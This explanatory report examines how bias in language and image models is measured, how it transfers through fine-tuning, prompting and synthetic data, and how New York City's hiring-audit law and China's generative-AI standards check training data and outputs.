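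The more serious flaws make it unclear what a test measures. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish racehorse with an American one. Another asks whether Vince had very little money because he was poor or because he was rich, so a model may prefer "poor" simply because it is the logical answer. The StereoSet item behind the paper's title mentions salmon, continues with an exchange student and carries the label "race". Blodgett and colleagues also question treating 50 percent as the ideal score, since nobody chose the pairs so that an unbiased model would score exactly that. The original checks had not revealed these problems. Nangia and colleagues reported that crowdworkers accepted 80 percent of a sample of their pairs. Görge and colleagues used a later, revised version of CrowS-Pairs.

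The scoring has a problem that revising the sentences does not solve. The original method measures how likely the rest of a sentence is, given the group word, so that a common name like "John" has no advantage over a rarer one like "Shaniqua". Nangia and colleagues knew of no reliable way to do this for models that predict text from left to right, as Llama does. Görge and colleagues instead compared the likelihoods of whole sentences. In most gender pairs, the stereotyped sentence is the one about women, so training that makes "she" more common can raise the score even if no stereotype becomes stronger. RedditBias has the same weakness, which may be why the cleaned models always did worse on it than the control. Görge and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the 1-billion-parameter model's CrowS-Pairs scores moved in the opposite direction.

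*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) raises doubts about BBQ as well. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was more like those from reasoning tests than those from other bias tests, perhaps because a model that reasons poorly may also answer "John". Developers often report this accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model. Görge and colleagues used BBQ's separate bias score, so the finding does not directly apply to their results.

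Bias benchmarks also often agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues found that results for gender and race on the same benchmark were more alike than results for gender on two different benchmarks. They caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because bias may have several independent parts. Still, a developer who reports results from one benchmark could get a different ranking from another.

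Even a sound measure of stereotypes may not predict decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to guess the social status of people with Chilean surnames, then had them score otherwise identical applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Seven models rated people with elite surnames as significantly more likely to have high status than people with common ones. In five of the eight, the surname's effect on decisions was demonstrably negligible, and no model showed a large advantage for elite names. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, a gap of 62 percentage points, but its decisions were almost the same for elite and common surnames. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, but a provider that lowers a stereotype score by cleaning its data can't assume that this will change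 how its hiring software ranks applicants.

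## What later fine-tuning and prompting do to bias

A developer that corrects its training data controls only the model it releases. Another company may fine-tune that model on its own records or write a prompt for it, and then find an output disparity that the developer thought it had removed. People often say the company "reintroduced" the bias, which can mean three things. The model may still contain an old association that the developer's tests missed. The company's records may have added a new bias. Or the developer may have trained the model not to act on an old association without removing it, and fine-tuning weakened the effect of that training. Cleaning the company's records removes the cause only if the records added the bias.

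### The bias transfer hypothesis

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), found no reliable correlation between a standard measure of bias in word embeddings and how unequally a finished application treats groups. Many researchers had measured bias in embeddings instead of applications because they assumed that a biased model would pass its bias on to whatever others built from it. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) re-examines the correlation using embedding and application measures that target the same bias, and notes that it is unclear what harm an embedding score captures.

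Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the assumption the bias transfer hypothesis: stereotypes that a language model picks up in pretraining become harmful behavior on specific tasks after fine-tuning. They tested it on RoBERTa with two tasks. In one, the model read online biographies, with the pronouns removed, and chose among 28 occupations. The dataset has over 400,000 biographies, and the researchers calculated

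bias for an occupation = share of women's biographies classified correctly ÷ share of men's biographies classified correctly

where "women" and "men" are people whose biographies originally used "she" or "he". In the other task, the model flagged toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Bias there meant flagging harmless comments more often when they mention a group, such as gay people or Muslims.

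Before fine-tuning, the team measured associations in the model, for instance whether it gave "she" or "he" a higher probability in "… is a nurse". They then added random noise to the model's word embeddings, removed gender from them with a debiasing algorithm, or skipped pretraining and started from random weights. If the hypothesis were right, these changes should have altered the bias after fine-tuning.

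Debiasing the embeddings hardly changed the fine-tuned model's bias when it classified biographies by occupation. However strong the debiasing, the model still recognized male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. A model with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations as the ordinary pretrained model (a correlation of 0.93), so it must have learned that pattern from the biographies. When the task was classifying toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64, and the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

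The team also ran a regression to compare the two possible sources:

log of the bias after fine-tuning = β₀ + β₁ × (the model's earlier bias) + β₂ × (women's share of the occupation's biographies) + adjustments for the test sentence and the model version

A 10 percent increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in the ratio. A reduction in the model's earlier bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent. Earlier bias mattered more for toxic comments. An increase of one standard deviation in that bias was associated with 3.7 percent more false alarms, compared with 6.3 percent more for a 10 percent increase in toxic mentions of the group.

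Steed and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by changing the fine-tuning data, and it mostly failed. When they balanced each occupation between men and women, the pattern of bias had a correlation of 0.94 with the original pattern. When they deleted every comment that mentioned one of the groups, the correlation was 0.93. The correlation disappeared only when they deleted those comments and also skipped pretraining. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had already learned from the web that "gay" often appears as an insult, so the association remained even without the word in the fine-tuning data. Although fine-tuning data can add a bias, removing mentions of a group from that data does not remove the associations the model already has with the group.

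Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiment at the bank Wells Fargo with BERT, a model of about 110 million parameters. Balancing the biographies again made no difference. To remove other words that reveal gender, the researchers then deleted from the biographies the 75 words whose embeddings were closest to "he" and "she". This reduced the pretrained model's bias for every occupation. In the CLIP experiments, by contrast, correcting for proxies had made association bias worse.

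Like the BabyLMs, the models in these experiments are small and not built like chatbots, so the results are more useful for explaining how transfer works than for predicting how much of it will occur in a current product.

### A correction that partly survived

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had already found a correction that later fine-tuning did not undo. They first trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech, penalizing it for basing its decisions on words that name groups of people. They then removed the model's final layer and fine-tuned the rest on a different hate-speech dataset, with no further correction.

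One test used 25,000 harmless sentences from the *New York Times* that mention a group. The table shows how many of them the final model wrongly flagged as hate speech, for datasets from two websites, Gab and Stormfront:

| Training | Final model for Gab | Final model for Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 28% | 27% |
| Other dataset first, no correction | 33% | 23% |
| Other dataset first, with correction | 25% | 19% |
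| Final dataset only, with correction | 19% | 16% |

The models corrected before the final round of training made fewer false alarms than the uncorrected ones, but more than models corrected during that round. The Gab results varied a lot between runs, so the Stormfront results are better evidence.

Jin and colleagues examined the model's internals and found that the penalty had made the model rely less on words for groups in its decisions. The penalty had also made this reliance hard to change through small adjustments to the model's parameters, so ordinary fine-tuning did little to restore it.

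The correction did not always carry over. When the team trained a model to classify biographies and then to resolve pronouns, its stereotype score on WinoBias was 10.5 points, compared with 8.0 for a model that had never seen the biographies. Correcting for gender during the biography stage lowered the score only to 9.3, so the biography training added more bias than the correction removed. Correcting for several biases at once was also unreliable, and in one combination, five of six runs produced a model that barely worked.

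Steed and colleagues saw no conflict between these results and their own, because the correction by Jin and colleagues is a round of fine-tuning. The kind of correction also matters. Jin and colleagues trained the whole model not to rely on group words, using a task much like the later one. Steed and colleagues edited the embeddings and then trained the model on hundreds of thousands of biographies, which gave it many chances to relearn the bias.

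### Old associations and "clean" data

A company might expect that a model will lose its bias if the fine-tuning data contain none. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why this can fail, using a simple linear model that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight. After each training example,

change in a weight = −step size × (prediction − correct answer) × value of the feature

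Suppose a model learns to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which only the dogs appear with people, and it gives the feature "person in the picture" a weight of 2 toward "dog". A company then fine-tunes the model on pictures without people. The feature's value is zero in all of these pictures, so the weight stays at 2 however long the training runs. When a customer uploads a picture of a cat on its owner's lap, the model still leans toward "dog".

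The team found the same effect in neural networks. They trained a model on pictures in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on pictures without people. The presence of a person still strongly affected its answers. In another test, they trained a model on pictures of mostly old men and young women, then fine-tuned it on pictures of women only, half young and half old. The model still tended to call men old.

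They also planted an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to some pictures of dogs. This let them vary the fine-tuning data and the number of layers they retrained:

| Fine-tuning data | Only the last layer can change | All layers can change |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Bias remains | Bias remains, but weaker |
| Yellow squares on random pictures | Bias remains in part | Bias disappears |

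An auditor would find no skew in data that lacks the feature, but training on that data doesn't teach the model to stop relying on the feature. That requires examples in which the feature appears and does not predict the answer. Even those may not be enough if the company retrains only the last layer, as many do to save computation. With that method, a dataset balanced by gender and age did not remove the link between men and age.

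The strength of the inherited bias did not depend on how many of the original pictures had the square. An auditor who ranks skews in the original dataset by how common they are could therefore dismiss a rare one that has just as much effect on the models others build.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They made one image model strongly biased by training it to classify people's gender, and trained three comparison models to recognize hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognize other attributes and compared the false alarms for women and men. Starting from the strongly biased model made no difference to the bias for seven of the eleven attributes, but increased it for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

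The starting model affected bias more when an attribute was closely linked to gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to see than gender. The starting model's effect shrank as the number of photographs grew, and disappeared at around 512 photographs for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A small company with a few hundred examples is therefore more exposed to bias in another developer's model than a large company with more data.

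The researchers could also correct the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, they raised women's share of the photographs with a given attribute from 20 to 30 percent, which cut the bias almost in half without lowering performance. They advise developers to choose proportions that offset the starting model's bias, even if these don't match the population the system will be used on. An auditor who checked only the fine-tuning data could rate such a dataset as less representative, although it produces a fairer model.

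Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the model's layers. That explains part of the difference, but in the tests with dogs and with women's faces, the bias persisted even when all layers could change. The fine-tuning data contained no people in the first test and no men in the second. Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning data always included both men and women, so their model could learn that gender was a poor predictor.

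### Prompting leaves the associations in place

Many companies never change a model's parameters and only write a prompt. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied what happens to bias in that case, with models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families that have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used the WinoBias sentences in two ways. First they let the model continue the text and recorded which of two occupations it linked to the pronoun. Then they asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples in the prompt. In both cases they calculated

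bias for an occupation = how often the model chooses it when the pronoun is male − how often it does when the pronoun is female

Across occupations, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in every model. On a different test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for both age and socioeconomic status, but as low as 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

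As with the image models, the correlation does not measure the size of the bias. When the researchers asked the largest Llama model a multiple-choice question, the average size of its bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points, but the correlation stayed at 0.94.

Sivakumar and colleagues recommend fixing bias before prompting. This is plausible because prompting does not change a model's parameters, but they did not test it by debiasing a model and prompting it again. They also make no claim about causes.

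They did test many prompts meant to reduce bias. These are some of the results for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.8 points | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 points | 0.96 |
| Model first explains possible stereotypes | 29.0 points | 0.97 |
| 100 examples that go against the stereotypes | 15.1 points | 0.91 |
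| Question asked first with neutral placeholders | 5.7 points | 0.69 |
| Statement that most people in each job are of the less typical gender | 9.3 points | −0.47 |
| The same statement with "all" in place of "most" | 18.1 points | −0.62 |

The examples in the fourth row came mostly from the occupations where the model was most biased, so whoever wrote the prompt had to measure the bias first. The last two prompts partly reversed the stereotypes, which is why the correlations are negative. Writing them requires knowing every stereotype in advance, and a false statement about all drummers is unsuitable for a product. Neutral placeholders worked best here, but they left the correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three models, and none of the methods worked consistently.

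Most of the bias appeared in sentences where the pronoun could refer to either occupation. With the question alone, bias averaged 48.7 points in those sentences and 7.3 in sentences with only one correct reading. A company whose task has clear answers in the text will therefore see much less bias than one whose task requires the model to guess.

The results differ from those of the fine-tuning studies largely because the two methods change different things. In the linear model above, fine-tuning changes the weights, while prompting changes only the features. With enough examples, fine-tuning can replace an association, but a prompt can only add information that competes with it in one answer, leaving the association intact for the next user. Fine-tuning also adds a second dataset with its own biases, which weakens the link to the original model, whereas a prompt without examples adds no dataset.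 Steed and colleagues found correlations of 0.43 and 0.59 between bias before and after fine-tuning, and attributed most of this to stereotypes common to both datasets.

The choice of measure also explains some of the contrast. Many earlier researchers used quite different tests before and after fine-tuning, which can hide a relationship between the results. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and formula both times, which makes a close match easier to find.

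### Bias from synthetic training data

Companies that lack enough records often have a language model write more. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested how training on such a mix affects a model. They started with real biographies of architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They replaced 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of these with biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the same model on the mix. The total stayed at 3,600 biographies, so any change came from the kind of text rather than the amount.

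Some prompts for the synthetic biographies named only a profession. Others specified a gender, used a name that suggests one, or described a man and a woman who work at the same place and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". The team then tested the fine-tuned models on recognizing professions, recommending salaries and choosing whom to hire.

With synthetic data, the model recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but raised men's more, which widened the pay gap under nearly every type of prompt. Charts from Li and colleagues show that the model initially recognized women's professions more accurately than men's, by several percentage points. Synthetic data made it more accurate for men and less accurate for women, which narrowed the gap, although Li and colleagues describe it as widening.

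Counting the men and women in a dataset can mislead an auditor about which group the model will favor. When prompts named only a profession, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect. Yet when the team repeated the process for five rounds, with half the data synthetic each time, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. Accuracy declined for both. In the hiring task, the model chose candidates with Arabic names less and less often and those with Spanish names more often, although the biographies were meant to test gender.

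GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction. After the team fine-tuned it on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic, it recommended lower salaries for men, higher salaries for women, and more women for hire. It had already preferred women by a wide margin in the hiring task. Four Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, behaved like Llama, and a DeepSeek model of similar size behaved like GPT-4o-mini. Larger Qwen models generally had larger pay gaps. The researchers suggest that training on synthetic data reinforces whatever preference a model already has, including one that developers introduced while trying to make it fairer. If so, the same instruction to add synthetic data could widen a gap at one company and reverse it at another.

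In separate experiments on culture, a small share of synthetic data improved models' detection of spam and offensive language but worsened their detection of misogyny, homophobia and insults. A company that tested only for spam and offensive language would conclude that the data had helped.

Li and colleagues tried three remedies: putting a warning of possible bias in front of each synthetic text, masking words that reveal a group, and penalizing the model for representing synthetic and real texts differently. Each helped in some cases, but none worked across all tasks and types of bias. Masking did least for the gender tasks, probably because a biography can reflect a stereotype without using any gendered word.

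### A hospital model that became less sensitive

Fine-tuning can also make a model less sensitive to who a patient is, even if nobody has tried to debias it. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide how urgently children in an emergency department need care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 245 cases curated by experts and about 117,000 case descriptions written by a language model, with urgency levels assigned by nurses.

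The team then added one line at a time to 352 real cases, for instance about the patient's race, language, insurance or housing, without changing the medical facts. They prompted the models to ignore such information unless it changed the clinical urgency. The original model changed its answer in 16.0 percent of cases and the fine-tuned one in 5.3 percent. Larger or medical models often did worse. A 27-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma changed its answer in 41.2 percent of cases.

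A model could score well on this test by ignoring every added line, so the researchers also added facts that should matter. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in all 352 cases, while the original model raised it in 85.8 percent.

The overall rate of changed answers is a poor measure of bias, however, because any extra line can unsettle a model. These are the numbers of patients, out of 352, whose urgency changed after three of the additions:

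| Added line | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 50 | 17 | 16 | 6 |
| Needs an interpreter | 31 | 60 | 13 | 6 |
| Arrived on a busy night or weekend | 25 | 29 | 37 | 10 |

Merely stating that a patient speaks English changed 67 of the original model's answers, so comparing the first two rows is a better guide to bias. The original model treated patients who need an interpreter as considerably more urgent than English speakers with the same symptoms, and fine-tuning almost eliminated that difference. But fine-tuning also increased the number of cases in which the model lowered a patient's urgency because the department was busy, from 25 to 37.

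The test also can't detect bias in what the nurses wrote or in the urgency levels they assigned, because it changes a label and leaves the rest of the record alone. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies that found differences in triage by race, language and insurance. This matters for data rules because a model that has learned from such decisions could ignore the word "uninsured" and still repeat those differences through other details in the notes.

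The team repeated the test on 245 handbook-style cases from another source, and the fine-tuned model again changed few answers. Its training data also included 245 handbook-style cases. If the two sets overlap, the result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave on new cases.

### Finding out where a bias came from

A company that discovers a disparity after fine-tuning could use three comparisons to trace its source. First, it could prompt the original model to do the same task without fine-tuning it. If the disparity is already there, the model had the association before fine-tuning and the developer's tests missed it. Second, it could fine-tune a different starting model on the same records, as Steed and colleagues did in the extreme case of a model without pretraining. If the disparity appears again, the records are probably the source. Third, it could fine-tune the original model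 on unrelated, harmless text. If the disparity grows, fine-tuning itself has probably weakened the developer's correction.

The causes can also combine. Suppose the gap in selection rates between two groups is 2 percentage points when the model is only prompted, 4 after it is fine-tuned on unrelated text, 5 when a different model is fine-tuned on the company's records, and 12 when the original model is fine-tuned on those records. No single comparison explains the 12-point gap. The records may be reviving an association that the developer had suppressed, and the company might remove most of the gap by correcting its records or switching models, since either change alone could be enough.

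Fine-tuning on unrelated text doesn't necessarily make bias worse. When Görge and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on uncleaned text as a control, its scores on all four standard bias tests moved closer to the ideal. Among these studies, the experiment by Jin and colleagues measures lost restraint most directly, but it covers small classifiers that had learned to disregard certain words. A chatbot may show restraint by refusing a request or balancing an answer, and the classifier results don't show how well those habits survive later fine-tuning. There is reason to doubt that such habits replace the model's underlying associations. Sivakumar and colleagues compared versions of two models before and after instruction training. Average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in one and from 30.9 to 29.5 in the other, but the pattern across occupations hardly changed.

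## Laws that measure outputs: New York City and China

A company that adapts a model can check how it treats different groups by running the finished system and comparing the results. New York City has required employers to have their hiring software tested this way since July 2023. The city was the first place in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months. Under China's rules for chatbots and other generative services, providers check samples of both the training text and the answers.

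### Which hiring tools need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen applicants, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

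These duties fall on the employer, although most employers lease such tools from vendors. If a New York hospital used the nursing software from the earlier example, the hospital, not the developer, would be responsible for the audit.

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the city's law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 30 percent and the interview 35 percent is therefore not covered, but would be if it swapped the two weights. The law also doesn't apply when an employer uses software to search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, so an unaudited tool can influence who hears about a job.

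### Working out an impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. This happens three times: for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two. The department's rule includes an illustrative audit of a résumé-screening tool, from which these rows come:

| Comparison | Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
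|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Race and ethnicity | Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| Combinations | White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Combinations | Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

For Black applicants, the calculation is 170 ÷ 390 = 0.436, and 0.436 ÷ 0.517 = 0.84. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 often counts as a warning sign under the four-fifths rule. Only Native American women fall below 0.8 in the example.

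The auditor could lawfully leave that ratio out, because the rule lets auditors skip any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and Native American women make up 0.7 percent. The summary would still have to explain the omission and give the group's numbers, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

Some tools score applicants, and the employer decides whom to select. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

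The published summary must give the ratios, the numbers used to calculate them, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It doesn't have to show that the tool is fair. The law sets no minimum ratio, and New York City confirms in its guidance that an employer doesn't have to act on a poor result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

The auditor does not have to examine the training data either. *Null Compliance* points out that auditors typically have no direct access to it, because it belongs to the vendor. The audit uses records of the tool's past decisions, or test data if there are too few records. The city has set no requirements for test data. Employers may also exclude some of their records, such as those from a particular period, as long as they disclose the exclusion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which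 uses the law as a case study, adds that the rules leave much to the auditor, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Few published audits

Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance*, a larger search in October and November 2023, 155 students looked through the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it reveals little about employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

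The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that their tool is out of scope, or might have hidden the report too well for the students to find. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

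Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the students started looking.

The penalties make ignoring the law a reasonable gamble. An employer that does so risks at most $1,500 a day for using the tool, or about $547,500 a year, whereas publishing a low ratio could give evidence to the other side in a much more expensive discrimination case. Employers with favorable ratios are therefore probably more likely to publish them, so nobody can use the published ratios to tell whether hiring tools in the city have become fairer.

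### The Comptroller's review and the changes of 2026

The department waited mainly for complaints and received few. Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, told a City Council committee that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. State auditors phoned the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found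 at least 17 possible violations in the same 32.

Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report, says there were two complaints in those two years. Complaints would probably be rare even if violations were common, because a rejected applicant rarely knows what software an employer used or how much weight it had. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the Comptroller recommended that the department look for its own leads and regularly use the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the recommendations.

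Stricter enforcement looks more likely. The city's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. A bill from May would add an office for complaints about AI. None of this changes what an audit must measure, and an employer with an impact ratio of 0.3 can still comply fully with Local Law 144.

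Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect. This goes further than New York City's law because it forbids the discriminatory result, but it does not require an audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires written notices instead of an audit. According to Cunningham and Witt, a Connecticut court may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing when it judges a discrimination claim, so employers there have some reason to test voluntarily.

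### China's checks on training text and answers

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination both when they select training data and when they run the service. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that sets numerical criteria for meeting this duty. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The figures given here come from the 2024 document and may differ in some details from those in the standard.

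A provider first assesses each source of training text and may not use one if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96 percent must pass. Keyword filters and classifiers check at least 10 percent of the corpus, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass. To test the outputs, the provider builds a bank of questions, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

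Up to 160 of the 4,000 training items may fail the human check, and up to 100 of the 1,000 answers may fail their own check. The lower required pass rate for answers isn't necessarily more lenient, because the test questions target known risks, while the training items are a random sample of mostly harmless text.

An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Discrimination is one of the main categories, with entries for ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health. The list also covers political content, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights, and a single pass rate applies to all the risks together. If 25 of the 1,000 questions concern gender discrimination, a model that gives sexist answers to all 25 and acceptable answers to the rest scores 97.5 percent and passes easily.

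A bigger limitation is that reviewers judge one item at a time, while representation bias and association bias are properties of a whole dataset, and an output disparity appears only across many answers. If 90 of the 100 doctors in a corpus are men, each sentence about a doctor may be acceptable, and all 100 pass. If a chatbot recommends lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men, each recommendation may read well on its own. Reviewers would notice the pattern only if they compared answers to matching questions, which a pass rate for individual answers doesn't require.

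Independent researchers have found patterns of this kind in Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In the earlier experiments, synthetic biographies widened the models' gender gap in recommended salaries, and one model rated patients who needed an interpreter as more urgent than English speakers. These results are weak evidence about the Chinese checks, because the researchers downloaded the models and ran their own tasks, while the checks apply to services offered to the public in China. But both disparities appeared only when groups were compared, and neither would have lowered a pass rate for offensive answers.

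### Three cases the laws treat differently

A vendor's training records might be heavily skewed toward men while its tool selects men and women at equal rates, because post-training or an adjusted threshold has corrected the result. A New York auditor would report an impact ratio of 1 and have no reason to ask about the records. That is the right outcome for the applicants, as long as the correction lasts. The Chinese check on training text would not detect a skew in how often men appear either, but a corpus with too much openly hateful text would fail it, even if post-training had taught the model never to repeat that text. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act could require the vendor to address the skew in the records even though the outputs are already equal.

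In the reverse case, the corpus is balanced but the tool's results are skewed, as in the face-recognition experiments. The New York audit can detect such a disparity if it affects selection by sex or race. The employer must then publish it but may keep using the tool unless another law forbids that. Both the corpus and the individual answers would pass China's checks. Under the AI Act, the vendor would have a well-documented dataset, and whether anyone noticed the disparity would depend largely on which metrics the vendor chose.

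Any test of outputs can become outdated if the tool changes afterward. New York's audit is valid for a year. If a vendor retrains the model one month after the audit, the employer may be able to rely on the old result for eleven more months, because the rule doesn't define when an altered tool becomes a new one. The employer can also change the results without changing the model, by selecting a different share of applicants. A tool may have an impact ratio near 1 when the employer selects the top 40 percent of applicants, but a much lower ratio when the employer selects only the top 5 percent.

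Under China's 2024 document, providers are to repeat their assessment after important updates, which handles this case better than a fixed date does. People could still disagree about whether smaller changes, such as a reworded prompt, count as important, and experiments by Sivakumar and colleagues showed that such changes can matter.

### Objections to output tests

One objection is that a test finds only the problems its designers had in mind. New York's audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50 can have perfect ratios. The audit also leaves out error rates. The city chose both limits, and auditors can go beyond them. A data audit has the same weakness, since someone has to decide which groups and associations to count. New York's approach has an advantage over stereotype benchmarks like CrowS-Pairs. With historical records, the auditor measures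 decisions about real applicants and doesn't have to guess whether a model's preference between two invented sentences would affect anyone.

Critics also worry that developers will tune a system to the test. This is a serious concern in China, where the provider writes its own question bank and could train the model on those questions. The limit on refusals blocks the crudest approach, refusing anything that mentions women or minorities. A regulator could also test the system with its own unpublished questions.

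Tuning is less of a problem in New York when the audit uses selection rates from real hiring, because the employer can raise a low ratio only by selecting more people from the group with the low rate or fewer from the others, which changes outcomes for real applicants. It is more of a problem for tools that give scores, because a vendor could equalize the shares of each group that score above the median without changing the top of the ranking. So far, though, the evidence from New York points more to unpublished results than to tuned ones. The city keeps no central register of audits, and creating one would make it harder to hide an unfavorable report.

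Small samples are a problem in both places. In the city's example, selecting one more of the 17 Native American women would raise their impact ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. Even if the tool treated them exactly like white men, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the example more than a third of the time. The ratio for Black applicants is higher, at 0.84, but it is much stronger evidence of a real difference. With 390 Black and 797 white applicants, chance alone would produce a gap that size less than 1 percent of the time. An employer that used only the four-fifths rule, which flags ratios below 0.8, would investigate the result for Native American women and miss the one for Black applicants.

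The city lets employers enlarge the sample by pooling their records, even if they use the tool for different jobs. Pooling can hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. Each company has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the pooled audit shows 80 of 200 for both sexes and a ratio of 1. Combining several years of one employer's records would avoid this problem if the tool and the jobs stayed much the same. Reporting a margin of error next to each ratio would take almost no extra work.

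The hardest objection to answer is that many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to use software that guesses them from names or other clues. The illustrative audit leaves out 250 people for this reason, about 9 percent of everyone the tool assessed. Its ratio for women is 0.98, but it would be 0.81 in the extreme case where all 250 were women whom the tool rejected. A reader of the summary can't rule out a ratio between the two.

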